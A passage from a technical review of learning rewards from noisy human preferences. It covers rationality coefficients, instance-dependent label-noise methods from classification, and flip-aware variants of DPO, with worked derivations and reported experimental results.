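where Z makes the probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1. The exponent is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in θ_R when θ_β is fixed and linear in θ_β when θ_R is fixed. Lerner states no constraint that would keep β(s) positive.

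In this model, the probability of a trajectory depends only on the product of β(s) and the cost, so a low β(s) has the same effect as a low cost in state s. Someone with β(s) = 0 in a swamp plans routes through it as if wading had no cost. This may describe a person who doesn't notice swamps, but it poorly describes one who fears them and gets lost once inside.

The evidence for the model is slight. Lerner generated trajectories in a small gridworld (a toy environment of squares) from known parameters, θ_R = [0, 1] and θ_β = [1, 100]. He reports that he could recover them accurately from a discrete set of candidates, though he had not compiled rigorous results. He also planned tests on human data from a cooperative cooking game, including whether the learned rewards generalise and whether the model predicts people's actions, but says he failed to run them.

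Lerner also remarks that with only one demonstrator the reward and rationality parameters are redundant, and the data can't be used to tell which set is which. The matrix Φ_ξ is symmetric, so exchanging θ_R and θ_β leaves the probability of every trajectory unchanged. In the gridworld test, the swapped pair θ_R = [1, 100] and θ_β = [0, 1] would explain the trajectories just as well. His remedy is to fit the model to several people who share a reward but differ in θ_β.

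*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024), the successor to the 2022 method, dropped state dependence. It gives each demonstrator one β and a personal error in the reward they pursue. It improved on standard inverse reinforcement learning by 30% on average in the paper's gridworld, with the largest gains where demonstrators pursued a mistaken reward with little noise. The baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also has one coefficient per demonstrator, fixed before the reward is fitted.

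### What a low coefficient does to training

The forms above differ in where β comes from, but with the logistic choice rule they have the same effect on a comparison once β is set. Let Δ be the current estimate of the reward gap in favour of the option the person chose. The log-likelihood of the choice is log σ(βΔ). The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), so by the chain rule

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) = \beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

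This is the comparison's pull, or how strongly it pushes the estimated gap upwards. The factor in brackets is the probability the model gave to the option the person rejected, so surprising choices have a larger pull. β multiplies this probability. Similarly, in Beliaev and Pedarsani's gradient for demonstrations, each demonstrator's influence on the shared reward is proportional to their β.

A low β therefore shrinks the pull of a comparison, most of all when the choice contradicts the current estimate. It also raises the gap that a given rate of agreement implies. Suppose a fraction p of the answers to a query favour A, and let Δ now be the gap in favour of A. Adding up the pulls in both directions gives, per answer,

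$$p\,\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big) - (1-p)\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta) = \beta\,\big(p-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

The pulls balance when σ(βΔ) = p, which means

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 75% agreement, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.10, so the implied reward gap is 0.55 at β = 2 and 2.20 at β = 0.5. The gap is larger at the lower β because people who are worse at telling the options apart would reach the same agreement only if the options differed more.

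Changing β rescales the gap Δ that the labels imply, so lowering β is different from lowering a comparison's weight, although researchers often describe it that way. Suppose β stays at 1 and the researcher multiplies the loss on a query by a weight v. The total pull on Δ is then v(p − σ(Δ)), which is zero at the same gap for every positive v. With 75% agreement, the implied gap is 1.10 whether v is 2 or 0.01, and v changes only how much the evidence for that gap counts.

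A low coefficient and a low weight also behave differently during training. The following figures are the pull of a single comparison under three settings:

| Current gap in favour of the chosen option | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 with weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.96 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

At a gap of zero, a coefficient of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5 are equivalent, so "reweighting", the term Horter and colleagues also use for their method, is a fair description of early training. The description fails later because, once the estimated gap passes about 1.16, a comparison with β = 0.5 produces a larger gradient than one with β = 2. If each query has a single answer and the reward function is flexible enough to fit them all, training will push the supposedly unreliable comparisons to the largest gaps, because predicting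 the recorded answer with 95% probability takes a gap of 1.5 at β = 2 and 5.9 at β = 0.5.

In the earlier example of the greeting and the technical explanations, the true gap was 1 for both, but a model with β = 1 inferred gaps of 2 and 0.5. Rescaling with the right coefficients restores both gaps to 1. Reweighting leaves them at 2 and 0.5 if the reward function can fit each query separately. If it has to give both queries the same gap, equal weights give 1.11. If the greeting gets four times the weight of the explanations because its labels are more reliable, the shared gap rises to 1.58, which is further from the truth, since the model overestimates the greeting's gap.

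Rescaling can distort the implied gap. If the formula assigns β = 0.5 to a query whose true coefficient is 2, the implied gap becomes four times too large, whereas a mistaken weight doesn't change it. A researcher who has a rough guess about which labels are unreliable, but doesn't know how unreliable they are, may reasonably prefer weighting.

### When most people choose wrongly

A positive β(q) cannot represent a query on which most people choose the worse option. If β is positive, σ(βΔ) is above one half exactly when Δ is positive, so under the model the majority's choice is always the better option. Lowering β moves the predicted accuracy toward 50% but never below it.

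Horter and colleagues cite the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. People read that Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. Suppose 80% of labellers do so. At β = 1, the inferred reward is 1.39 higher for the wrong answer than for the right one. If the researcher recognises the question as a trap and lowers β to 0.1, the difference grows to 13.9. Giving the question a lower weight instead would have left the difference at 1.39.

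A formula that allows negative coefficients avoids the limit. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative β as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. In their simulation, β = c + c³/2 + c²/3, where the context c follows a standard normal distribution, so β is negative whenever c is, which is half the time. Their method still recovered the parameters, with smaller errors as the data grew. But it started from a known term, ψ₀(c) = c, which has the same sign as β in every context. Without such a term, the same data would fit both a majority that is wrong about everything and a majority that is right, with rewards of the opposite sign.

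Another option is to model the mistake as an error in the reward. In Beliaev and Pedarsani's model, a demonstrator's choices follow the true reward plus a personal error, so they can be consistent but wrong. For two options, the probability of choosing the first becomes σ(β(Δ + b)), where b is the bias towards it, and the majority picks the worse option whenever b outweighs Δ. This seems to describe the Linda problem better than a negative β does, since people who get it wrong aren't trying to give the less probable answer.

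The answer-dependent coefficient of Horter and colleagues is also not subject to the limit. Suppose three labellers choose the wrong answer, each with coefficient β_w, and one chooses the right answer, with coefficient β_r. At a gap of zero, the wrong choices contribute a total of 3β_w/2 to the gradient, and the right choice contributes β_r/2 in the opposite direction. The fitted gap therefore favours the right answer if β_r is more than three times β_w.

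They tested this case with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Without training on these labels, the language model answered 42% of the 2,900 test questions correctly. Training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 2%, while training with the answer-dependent coefficient raised it to 68%. The failure at every fixed value follows from the mathematics, since no positive constant changes which answer the majority favours.

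The information that overturned the majority came from a language model's judgments of the answers and from 20 annotated examples for each type of bias. The researchers used the examples to reverse the model's scores where it was systematically wrong. The method beat the fixed coefficient by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but the gain was at most one point on the four types where the model's accuracy was below 55%.

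## Noisy-label methods from classification

A researcher can let the flip probability ε vary from query to query instead of the temperature. Most methods for doing this come from classification, the task of sorting examples such as photographs into classes. Classifiers learn from annotators' labels, some of which are wrong. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s.

### The transition function

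Each example x has a clean label y, which is the one it should have, and a noisy label ỹ, which is the one in the dataset. With two classes, + and −, a transition function gives every example two flip probabilities:

$$\varepsilon_+(x) = P(\tilde y = - \mid y = +, x), \qquad \varepsilon_-(x) = P(\tilde y = + \mid y = -, x)$$

With more than two classes, a transition matrix T(x) describes the label noise. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example x of class i gets label j.

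Researchers usually make one of three assumptions about this function. Under uniform noise, the flip probability is the same everywhere. With ten classes and ε = 18%, annotators would label a truck as a frog 2% of the time and as an automobile 2% of the time. Class-conditional noise depends on the clean label, so annotators can confuse trucks with automobiles more than with frogs, but the risk is the same for every truck. Instance-dependent noise also depends on the photograph, so annotators may mislabel a blurred truck more often than a sharp one. Class-conditional noise is still the standard assumption. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between examples.

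Let η(x) be the probability that the clean label is positive, and η̃(x) the probability that the noisy label is. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, relate the two:

$$\tilde\eta(x) = \big(1-\varepsilon_+(x)\big)\,\eta(x) + \varepsilon_-(x)\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big)$$

These methods require ε₊(x) + ε₋(x) < 1 for every example. If the sum were 1, η̃ would equal ε₋ regardless of η, and the noisy labels would contain no information about the clean ones.

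### Correcting the loss when ε is known

If ε is known and is the same for every example and both classes, rearranging the formula gives η = (η̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.45, if 52% of the noisy labels are positive, then 70% of the clean ones are, and if 54% of the noisy labels are positive, then 90% of the clean ones are. A sampling error of 2 percentage points in the noisy labels therefore becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate. A small error in ε also distorts the estimate. If ε is taken to be 0.47 instead of 0.45, the 54% gives an estimate of 117%, which is impossible for a probability.

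To train a classifier, the researcher needs a corrected loss. Menon and colleagues credit Natarajan and others with a 2013 method that corrects any loss. Let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be the loss of the current prediction if the label is positive or negative. The corrected losses, marked with a tilde, should equal the clean loss on average over the random flips:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell_+ + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell_- = \ell_+, \qquad \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell_- = \ell_-$$

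Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

$$\tilde\ell_+ = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ - \varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and the same formula with the signs exchanged gives ℓ̃₋. The average is now right, but the spread is larger. The two corrected losses differ by (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)/(1 − 2ε), so each random flip moves the loss by that much. The variance this adds is proportional to ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)². Counting only this variance, the number of labels needed for a given precision grows as follows:

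| Flip probability | Labels needed, relative to ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 43 |
| 0.45 | 176 |
| 0.49 | 4,443 |

The logistic loss has a further problem. If t is the classifier's score for the positive class, then ℓ₊ = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and ℓ₋ = ℓ₊ + t, so the corrected loss for a positive label is

$$\tilde\ell_+ = \log(1+e^{-t}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,t$$

The second term keeps falling as t grows, so this loss is unbounded below. A flexible model with one label per example can reduce the loss indefinitely by making every score more extreme, and the loss falls faster the closer ε is to ½.

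An alternative is to keep the ordinary loss and account for label flips in the predicted probability, as in the earlier formula for flipped labels. This loss cannot fall below −ln(1 − ε), but it does not restore the information lost to the flips. At ε = 0.45, the predicted probability of a positive label can only range from 45% to 55%, so distinguishing between scores still takes a lot of data.

### What survives when ε varies

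A classifier sometimes needs no correction at all. Suppose the flip probability ε(x) varies between examples but is the same for both clean labels and always below ½. The formula for η̃ then becomes

$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12 = \big(1-2\varepsilon(x)\big)\big(\eta(x)-\tfrac12\big)$$

The factor 1 − 2ε(x) is positive, so the noise doesn't change which label is more likely. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a classifier trained on noisy labels therefore makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels, even if ε(x) is unknown. Menon and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times its excess error on noisy labels, where ε_max is the largest flip probability. At ε_max = 0.45, the multiplier is 10.

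The guarantee covers only decisions made at a 50% threshold. A doctor who wants to act whenever the clean probability exceeds 20% would need to know ε(x), because the matching threshold for the noisy probability is 0.2 + 0.6ε(x), which varies by patient.

Label noise can also change how examples rank by probability. Suppose one example has a clean probability of 90% and a flip probability of 40%, and another has 70% and 5%. Their noisy probabilities are 58% and 68%, so their order is reversed. Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved if the noise is boundary-consistent, which roughly means that flips are most common at the decision boundary, where the clean probability η is ½, and rarer farther from it. The flip probabilities ε₊ and ε₋ for clean positive and negative labels may differ, but ε₊ − ε₋ must not increase as η rises. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotation,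 since people should make more mistakes on intrinsically hard examples.

They also test an algorithm, the Isotron, that uses the preserved order. It alternates between fitting a weighted sum of the features and fitting a curve that turns the sum into a probability. The curve can take any shape that never decreases, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the noise. On handwritten sixes and sevens with 45% of the labels flipped, the Isotron classified 81% of test digits correctly, against 69% for a standard linear method. On another digit dataset with 12% of the labels flipped, the linear method did slightly better, at 98.5% against 97.0%. Both tests used noise designed to be boundary-consistent.

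One simulation flipped each label with probability 1/(1 + e^|s|), where s is a score whose sign determines the clean label. The probability of a positive noisy label is therefore σ(s). If s is a reward gap, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, so the ordinary softmax rule can be read as boundary-consistent noise on a clean label that always marks the better option.

When ε₊ and ε₋ differ, even thresholding at 50% can give the wrong decision. Suppose the clean label is positive with probability 60%, and annotators flip 40% of positive labels but never flip negative ones. Then only 36% of the noisy labels are positive, so the threshold gives a negative prediction even though the clean label is more likely to be positive. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, under noise that can depend on both the instance and the label,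 no method can guarantee an excess error below some constant multiple of the average noise rate. Guaranteeing a lower error requires clean data or strong assumptions about the distribution.

### Selecting examples when the noise is bounded

One such assumption is an upper limit on each flip probability. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, use it to pick out examples whose more likely clean label they can infer with certainty. If that label is negative, η is at most ½, and the formula for η̃ gives

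$$\tilde\eta(x) \le \frac{1+\varepsilon_-(x)-\varepsilon_+(x)}{2} \le \frac{1+\varepsilon_{-,\max}}{2}$$

An example with a higher η̃ is therefore more likely to be positive. If annotators flip at most 30% of labels in either class, the method keeps examples whose estimated η̃ is above 65% or below 35%, and gives them the inferred label even if the annotator recorded a different one.

The discarded examples are the ambiguous ones, so the selected set is a biased sample. Cheng and colleagues obtain clean labels for a few of the discarded examples, chosen at random, and reweight the training set to resemble the full data. On a small image dataset with flip probabilities of up to 0.5, training on the noisy labels gave 69% accuracy, training on the selected examples alone gave 64%, and adding 20 clean labels to the selected examples gave 76%. Adding those clean labels to the noisy data made almost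 no difference. On handwritten digits, selection alone raised accuracy from 78% to 82%.

Few researchers know the bounds in advance. Cheng and colleagues suggest estimating them from the average noisy probability among an example's nearest neighbours, which worked about as well in their tests as knowing the bounds. But they generated all the noise in those tests artificially. Even the correct rule also depends on an estimate of η̃, which a flexible network can get wrong by memorising its labels.

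### Building the transition matrix from parts

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, assume that annotators' mistakes come from parts of an example. For instance, an annotator might misread a truck because its cab looks like a car. If photographs share a small number of parts, the flip probabilities can share them too:

$$T(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{r} h_j(x)\,P^j$$

Here P^j is the transition matrix of part j, and the weight h_j(x) measures how much of that part the example contains. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

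The procedure first trains a network on the noisy labels and takes its internal representation of each photograph. A matrix factorisation then finds r parts and, for each photograph, the weights that best rebuild its representation from those parts. Xia and colleagues assume that the same weights also combine the parts' transition matrices into T(x). Without that assumption, many combinations of weights and matrices would give the same T(x).

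The method estimates the matrices P^j from anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class. If x is certainly a truck, any other label is an error, and the noisy label probabilities at x are the truck row of T(x). Each class needs at least r anchor points. If none are available, the method uses examples that the network classifies with high confidence and learns a correction to the resulting matrices.

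In tests with synthetic label flips on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the best version of the method reached 54% accuracy when half the labels were flipped, compared with 45% for the strongest competitor and 39% for ordinary training. When 10% were flipped, it led the best competitor by only 2 points. On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing pictures with real labelling errors, the method scored 71.7% and a class-conditional competitor scored 71.0%. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the real noise varies between pictures, but a 0.7-point lead without error bars is weak evidence for that.

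### How many labels identify the noise

Anchor points, bounds and parts all supply information that noisy labels alone lack. If 70% of the noisy labels for some kind of example are positive, annotators may have made many mistakes or none, just as when 70 of 100 people choose A. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that the noisy probabilities determine the clean ones if the transition matrix is known, but cannot determine both the matrix and the clean probabilities without a further assumption.

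Several labels per example can. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, prove that in the general case three independent noisy labels are both necessary and sufficient. Consider a large set of similar photographs, each showing a cat or a dog, and two accounts of how annotators label them:

| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that show a cat | 50% | 80% |
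| Chance of calling a cat a cat | 90% | 75% |
| Chance of calling a dog a cat | 30% | 0% |
| One annotator says cat | 60% | 60% |
| Two annotators both say cat | 45% | 45% |
| Three annotators all say cat | 37.8% | 33.8% |

One or two labels per photograph cannot distinguish these accounts however many photographs there are, while three labels can. With two classes there are three unknowns, namely the share of cats and the two flip probabilities, and each extra label supplies one more equation. (Exchanging the words "cat" and "dog" throughout gives another solution, which researchers rule out by assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong.)

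The proof that three labels suffice uses a theorem from the 1970s by Joseph Kruskal. As reproduced in *InstanT* (2023), the theorem requires that the Kruskal ranks of the labels' transition matrices add up to at least 2K + p − 1, for K classes and p labels per example. A matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. If each matrix has the full rank K, the condition becomes pK ≥ 2K + p − 1, or p ≥ 2 + 1/(K − 1), so three labels are enough for any number of classes.

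The annotators' labels must be independent given the clean label, but they often aren't. If a dog looks like a cat, all three annotators may call it a cat, and their agreement will make the wrong label look reliable.

When each example has only one label, researchers sometimes borrow labels from similar examples. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) estimates the matrix of flip probabilities from how often an example's label agrees with those of its two nearest neighbours. The method can treat the three labels as labels of the same example only if the neighbours share its clean label and flip probabilities.

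### Noise on the classifier's scores

Other classifiers leave the labels alone and add noise to the scores, or logits, that the softmax rule turns into probabilities. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, have the network predict a mean score f(x) and a standard deviation s(x), then average the resulting probabilities over normally distributed noise. For two classes, a standard approximation gives

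$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(f(x)+s(x)z)\big] \approx \sigma\left(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1+\pi s(x)^2/8}}\right), \qquad z \sim N(0,1)$$

The noise therefore acts much like an input-dependent temperature. If f(x) is a reward gap, the corresponding rationality coefficient is β(x) = 1/√(1 + πs(x)²/8). It falls from 1 at s = 0 to 0.47 at s = 3, which lowers the probability of the favoured class from 88% to 72% when f = 2. Like a low β, and unlike a flip probability, this noise does not cap accuracy.

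With more than two classes, noise on the scores can represent kinds of uncertainty that a temperature can't. A temperature divides every score by the same number, so it spreads the uncertainty over all the classes. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier et al., 2021) lets the errors in different classes' scores be correlated. Errors that move together partly cancel when the scores are compared, as they do for the child comparing two bicycles. The model also has an ordinary softmax temperature, a constant that the researcher tunes to make training easier, which is separate from the variation in s(x). Like other networks that predict a variance, these classifiers can overfit.

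### Tests on human mistakes

Synthetic label flips follow whatever rule the researcher chose, so they can't show which rule people follow. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each picture, and the researchers counted mistakes by comparing the new labels with the originals. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and 40% of the pictures received at least one wrong label. Majority voting cut the error rate to 9%.

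These figures suggest that mistakes cluster on certain pictures. If every picture had the same error rate, all three workers would be right on about 56% of them, but all three were right on 60%. About 240 pictures received the same wrong label from all three workers, so comparing their answers would not have exposed these mistakes.

Some of this clustering could come from classes that are easy to confuse, so Wei and colleagues looked within classes. They sorted each class's pictures into five groups by visual features and compared each group's pattern of labels with synthetic noise that had the same average transition matrix. The differences were far too large for chance (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), so the class alone doesn't determine the flip probability. With 50,000 pictures, even a small effect could produce such a p-value, so the effect on training is a better guide to its size.

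To measure that effect, they trained the same methods on human and synthetic labels. The following accuracies are for the hardest set of labels, which contains a wrong label for every picture that received one:

| Method | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87% | 78% |
| Correction with a class-conditional matrix | 87% | 80% |
| Co-teaching+ (trains on examples with small losses) | 86% | 83% |
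| Divide-Mix (treats suspect examples as unlabelled) | 93% | 93% |

Human mistakes did more damage than synthetic ones at the same overall rate, and a class-conditional correction recovered only 2 of the 9 points lost. Wei and colleagues attribute the damage to people erring on misleading pictures, which networks memorise more easily. Divide-Mix, which doesn't estimate a transition matrix, lost almost nothing, although it also uses two networks and extra data augmentation, so the comparison isn't only about noise. Still, learning without the doubtful labels may be more useful than modelling the noise well. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that selecting which labels to trust can work considerably worse when noise depends on the example, because correct and incorrect labels become harder to tell apart.

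The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Ordinary training did 1.2 points worse with human labels than with synthetic ones, and several methods did slightly better. Some of the human labels that were counted as mistakes were correct. When a picture showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

Newer work still uses these human labels alongside synthetic noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) tests its losses on both, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) checks how closely its generated labels match those in CIFAR-10H, where about 50 people labelled each test picture. With that many labels per picture, researchers can compare whole distributions of answers instead of only error rates.

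### When the example is a pair of options

A comparison fits this framework if the example is an ordered pair (A, B) and the label is "first" or "second". These labels refer only to position, so listing the same options as (B, A) must reverse the label. The classifier's score must therefore change sign, as a reward gap does automatically. If the order of presentation has no effect on people, the flip probabilities satisfy ε₊(A, B) = ε₋(B, A). If they are also constants, they must be equal, and class-conditional noise reduces to uniform noise. A difference between the constants can only represent a bias towards one position.

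The flip probability can still depend on which option is better. Suppose labellers favour long answers and flip 30% of labels when the shorter answer is better, but only 5% when the longer one is. If the clean label favours the shorter answer 60% of the time, 44% of the recorded labels do. A flip probability that ignores which option is better cannot represent this bias. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) computes a probability of this kind for each comparison.

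Classification methods also usually treat the clean label as fixed, such as "truck" for a photograph of a truck. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's choice is random even before any label is flipped, which makes anchor points unreliable. For example, at β = 1 and a reward gap of 3, people choose the worse option 4.7% of the time without any flips. A researcher who treated that pair as an anchor point would count all of those choices as flips.

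Even when noise leaves the more likely label unchanged, it can distort the reward. With β = 1, a true reward gap of 2 and a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the better option wins 73% of the recorded comparisons. A model that doesn't account for flips would infer a gap of about 1. This error doesn't matter for a classifier that only has to pick the better option, but it matters for a reward function because the size of the gap also has to be right.

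Finally, preference datasets usually have one label per pair, and the identifiability theorem requires three. Collecting more labels from different people helps only if those people share a clean label, which they may not if they want different things. Using labels from similar pairs is also harder than with photographs, because two photographs with similar features probably show the same kind of object, but two pairs of essays on the same topic, in the same style and of the same length, can easily have opposite winners.

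## Flip probabilities that vary across preference comparisons

To apply instance-dependent label noise to preferences, a researcher lets the flip probability ε depend on the query. With β fixed at 1, the probability that the recorded label favours A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \big(1-\varepsilon(q)\big)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon(q)\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Xu and colleagues say a label might be reversed if, for example, a distraction makes the annotator careless or someone tampers with the data.

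### Flips compared with a temperature

A flip probability below one half caps agreement at 1 − ε(q), however large the reward gap Δ. To find the gap that a given level of agreement implies, let p be the share of labels that favour A and solve the formula for Δ:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon-p}$$

With 75% agreement and ε = 0.1, this is ln(0.65/0.15), or about 1.47, compared with 1.10 if there are no flips. A rationality coefficient of 0.75 would raise the gap by almost the same amount. But a coefficient stretches every gap by the same factor, while flips stretch large gaps much more than small ones:

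| Agreement | No extra noise | β = 0.75 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 2.31 | 2.71 |
| 89% | 2.09 | 2.79 | 4.37 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.93 | infinite |

Near the cap, a small error in ε therefore has a large effect on the implied gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise. Within that range, 75% agreement can imply any gap from 1.25 to 2.40, and at a flip rate of 25% the implied gap is infinite.

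If ε(q) is above one half, most labellers choose the worse option, which no positive β can represent. In the Linda problem, where 80% of labellers choose the wrong answer, ε = 0.9 implies that the right answer is better by 1.95. But allowing ε(q) above one half makes the model ambiguous, because replacing ε with 1 − ε and reversing the sign of Δ leaves every prediction unchanged.

The two kinds of noise overlap if ε may depend on the reward gap. If the flip probability falls along a suitable curve, from 25% for nearly equal options to 20% at a gap of 2 and 7% at a gap of 5, people choose each option with the same probability as they would with β = 0.5 and no flips. The cap distinguishes flips from a temperature only if ε does not approach zero as the gap grows.

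### Correcting for a constant flip rate

Two variants of DPO assume that ε is the same for every comparison. Conservative DPO (cDPO; Mitchell, 2023) weights the loss for the recorded label by 1 − ε and the loss for the opposite label by ε, then adds them. Robust DPO (rDPO; Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the corrected loss from classification.

The two methods move the estimate in opposite directions. With 75% agreement and ε = 0.1, rDPO undoes the label flips and recovers the gap of 1.47. cDPO applies the flips a second time, so it fits a probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 70%, which implies a gap of only 0.85.

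The methods also differ in how hard each comparison pushes up the estimated gap in favour of the recorded winner. Let s = σ(Δ) be the current probability of the recorded label before any flip. Chowdhury and colleagues derived this pull for DPO, cDPO and rDPO, and Xu and colleagues derived it for the flip mixture. The following formulas leave out a constant factor, and the figures show the pull at several gaps:

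| Loss | Pull | Gap −4 | Gap 0 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1-s$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | $1-s-\varepsilon$ | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | $1-s+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Flip mixture, ε = 0.1 | $\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)s}{(1-2\varepsilon)s+\varepsilon}(1-s)$ | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flip mixture, ε = 0.8 | as above | −0.01 | −0.30 | −0.23 | −0.05 |

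With one label per comparison and a flexible model, cDPO increases the gap until it reaches 2.2, where s is 90%, and reduces any larger gap. rDPO never stops increasing the gap, because its pull stays above 0.125. Only the flip mixture gives little weight to a label that strongly contradicts the current estimate. At ε = 0.8, it pushes the model towards the option labelled as worse.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the constant-rate methods on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They flipped labels at random and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of the time, rDPO 40.0% and cDPO 29.9%. The ranking was the same at 10% and 20%, as one would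 expect if cDPO corrects in the wrong direction.

Their simulations explain what a constant rate can and cannot repair. They defined the reward as a weighted sum of features, so they could measure both the total error in the fitted weights and the angle between the fitted and true weights. The following averages cover flip rates from 10% to 40%:

| Method | Error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Error, feature-dependent flips | Angle, feature-dependent flips |
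|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Flip mixture, constant ε | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Random flips mainly shrink the fitted reward, and a constant-rate correction restores much of its size. Flips that depend on a feature also shift the reward away from the correct direction, and knowing the average flip rate does little to fix this. On clean labels, both corrections increased the total error, from 0.16 for DPO to 0.31 for the constant-rate mixture and 0.45 for rDPO.

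Researchers can rarely tell from a single label whether someone flipped it. Suppose the true gap is 2, the flip probability is 10%, and the label favours the worse option. The chance that the label was flipped is only 45%, because people also make ordinary Bradley–Terry mistakes at that gap. Luo and colleagues prove that, when flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible test errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), where the gap Δ is known exactly. This is 12% at a gap of 2. To let ε vary across comparisons, a researcher has to pool evidence from many of them, usually through their features.

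### A flip model with features

Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method of Xu and colleagues, does this with logistic regression:

$$\varepsilon(q) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(q) + w_0\big)$$

The features h(q) come in three pairs, each made up of an average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them:

- the length of the response, since long responses are tiring to read
- its log-probability under the language model, a measure related to perplexity (how surprising the model finds a text), since surprising text may be harder to follow
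- its reward, as DPO computes it from the language model's own probabilities

None of these features depends on which response is better, so FA-DPO can learn that people make more mistakes when two responses differ greatly in length, but not that they favour the longer one. The last two pairs change as the language model trains. The reward difference lets ε depend on the estimated gap, so the flip model can partly reproduce the effect of a lower β.

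FA-DPO first warms up the language model by training it on the ordinary DPO loss. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so the language model should have roughly sensible preferences by the end of the warm-up. For each batch of comparisons, FA-DPO then updates the flip model for several steps with the language model held fixed, and updates the language model for several steps with the flip model held fixed.

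The warm-up matters because the derivative of a comparison's loss with respect to ε is proportional to 1 − 2s, which is zero when the language model's estimated gap between the two responses is zero. DPO starts from the reference model, where every estimated gap is zero, so the labels initially provide no information about flips. In an ablation with 20% of labels flipped, FA-DPO ranked 97–99% of test pairs correctly with the warm-up and 77–85% without it. Ordinary DPO ranked 84% correctly, so without the warm-up the flip model improved ranking little or not at all.

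#### Results with added flips

The main experiments used two sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback, whose labels come from scores by an AI model, and HH_Golden, a set of dialogues in which the chosen answers are far better than the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues added flips to the training data and measured how often each trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly:

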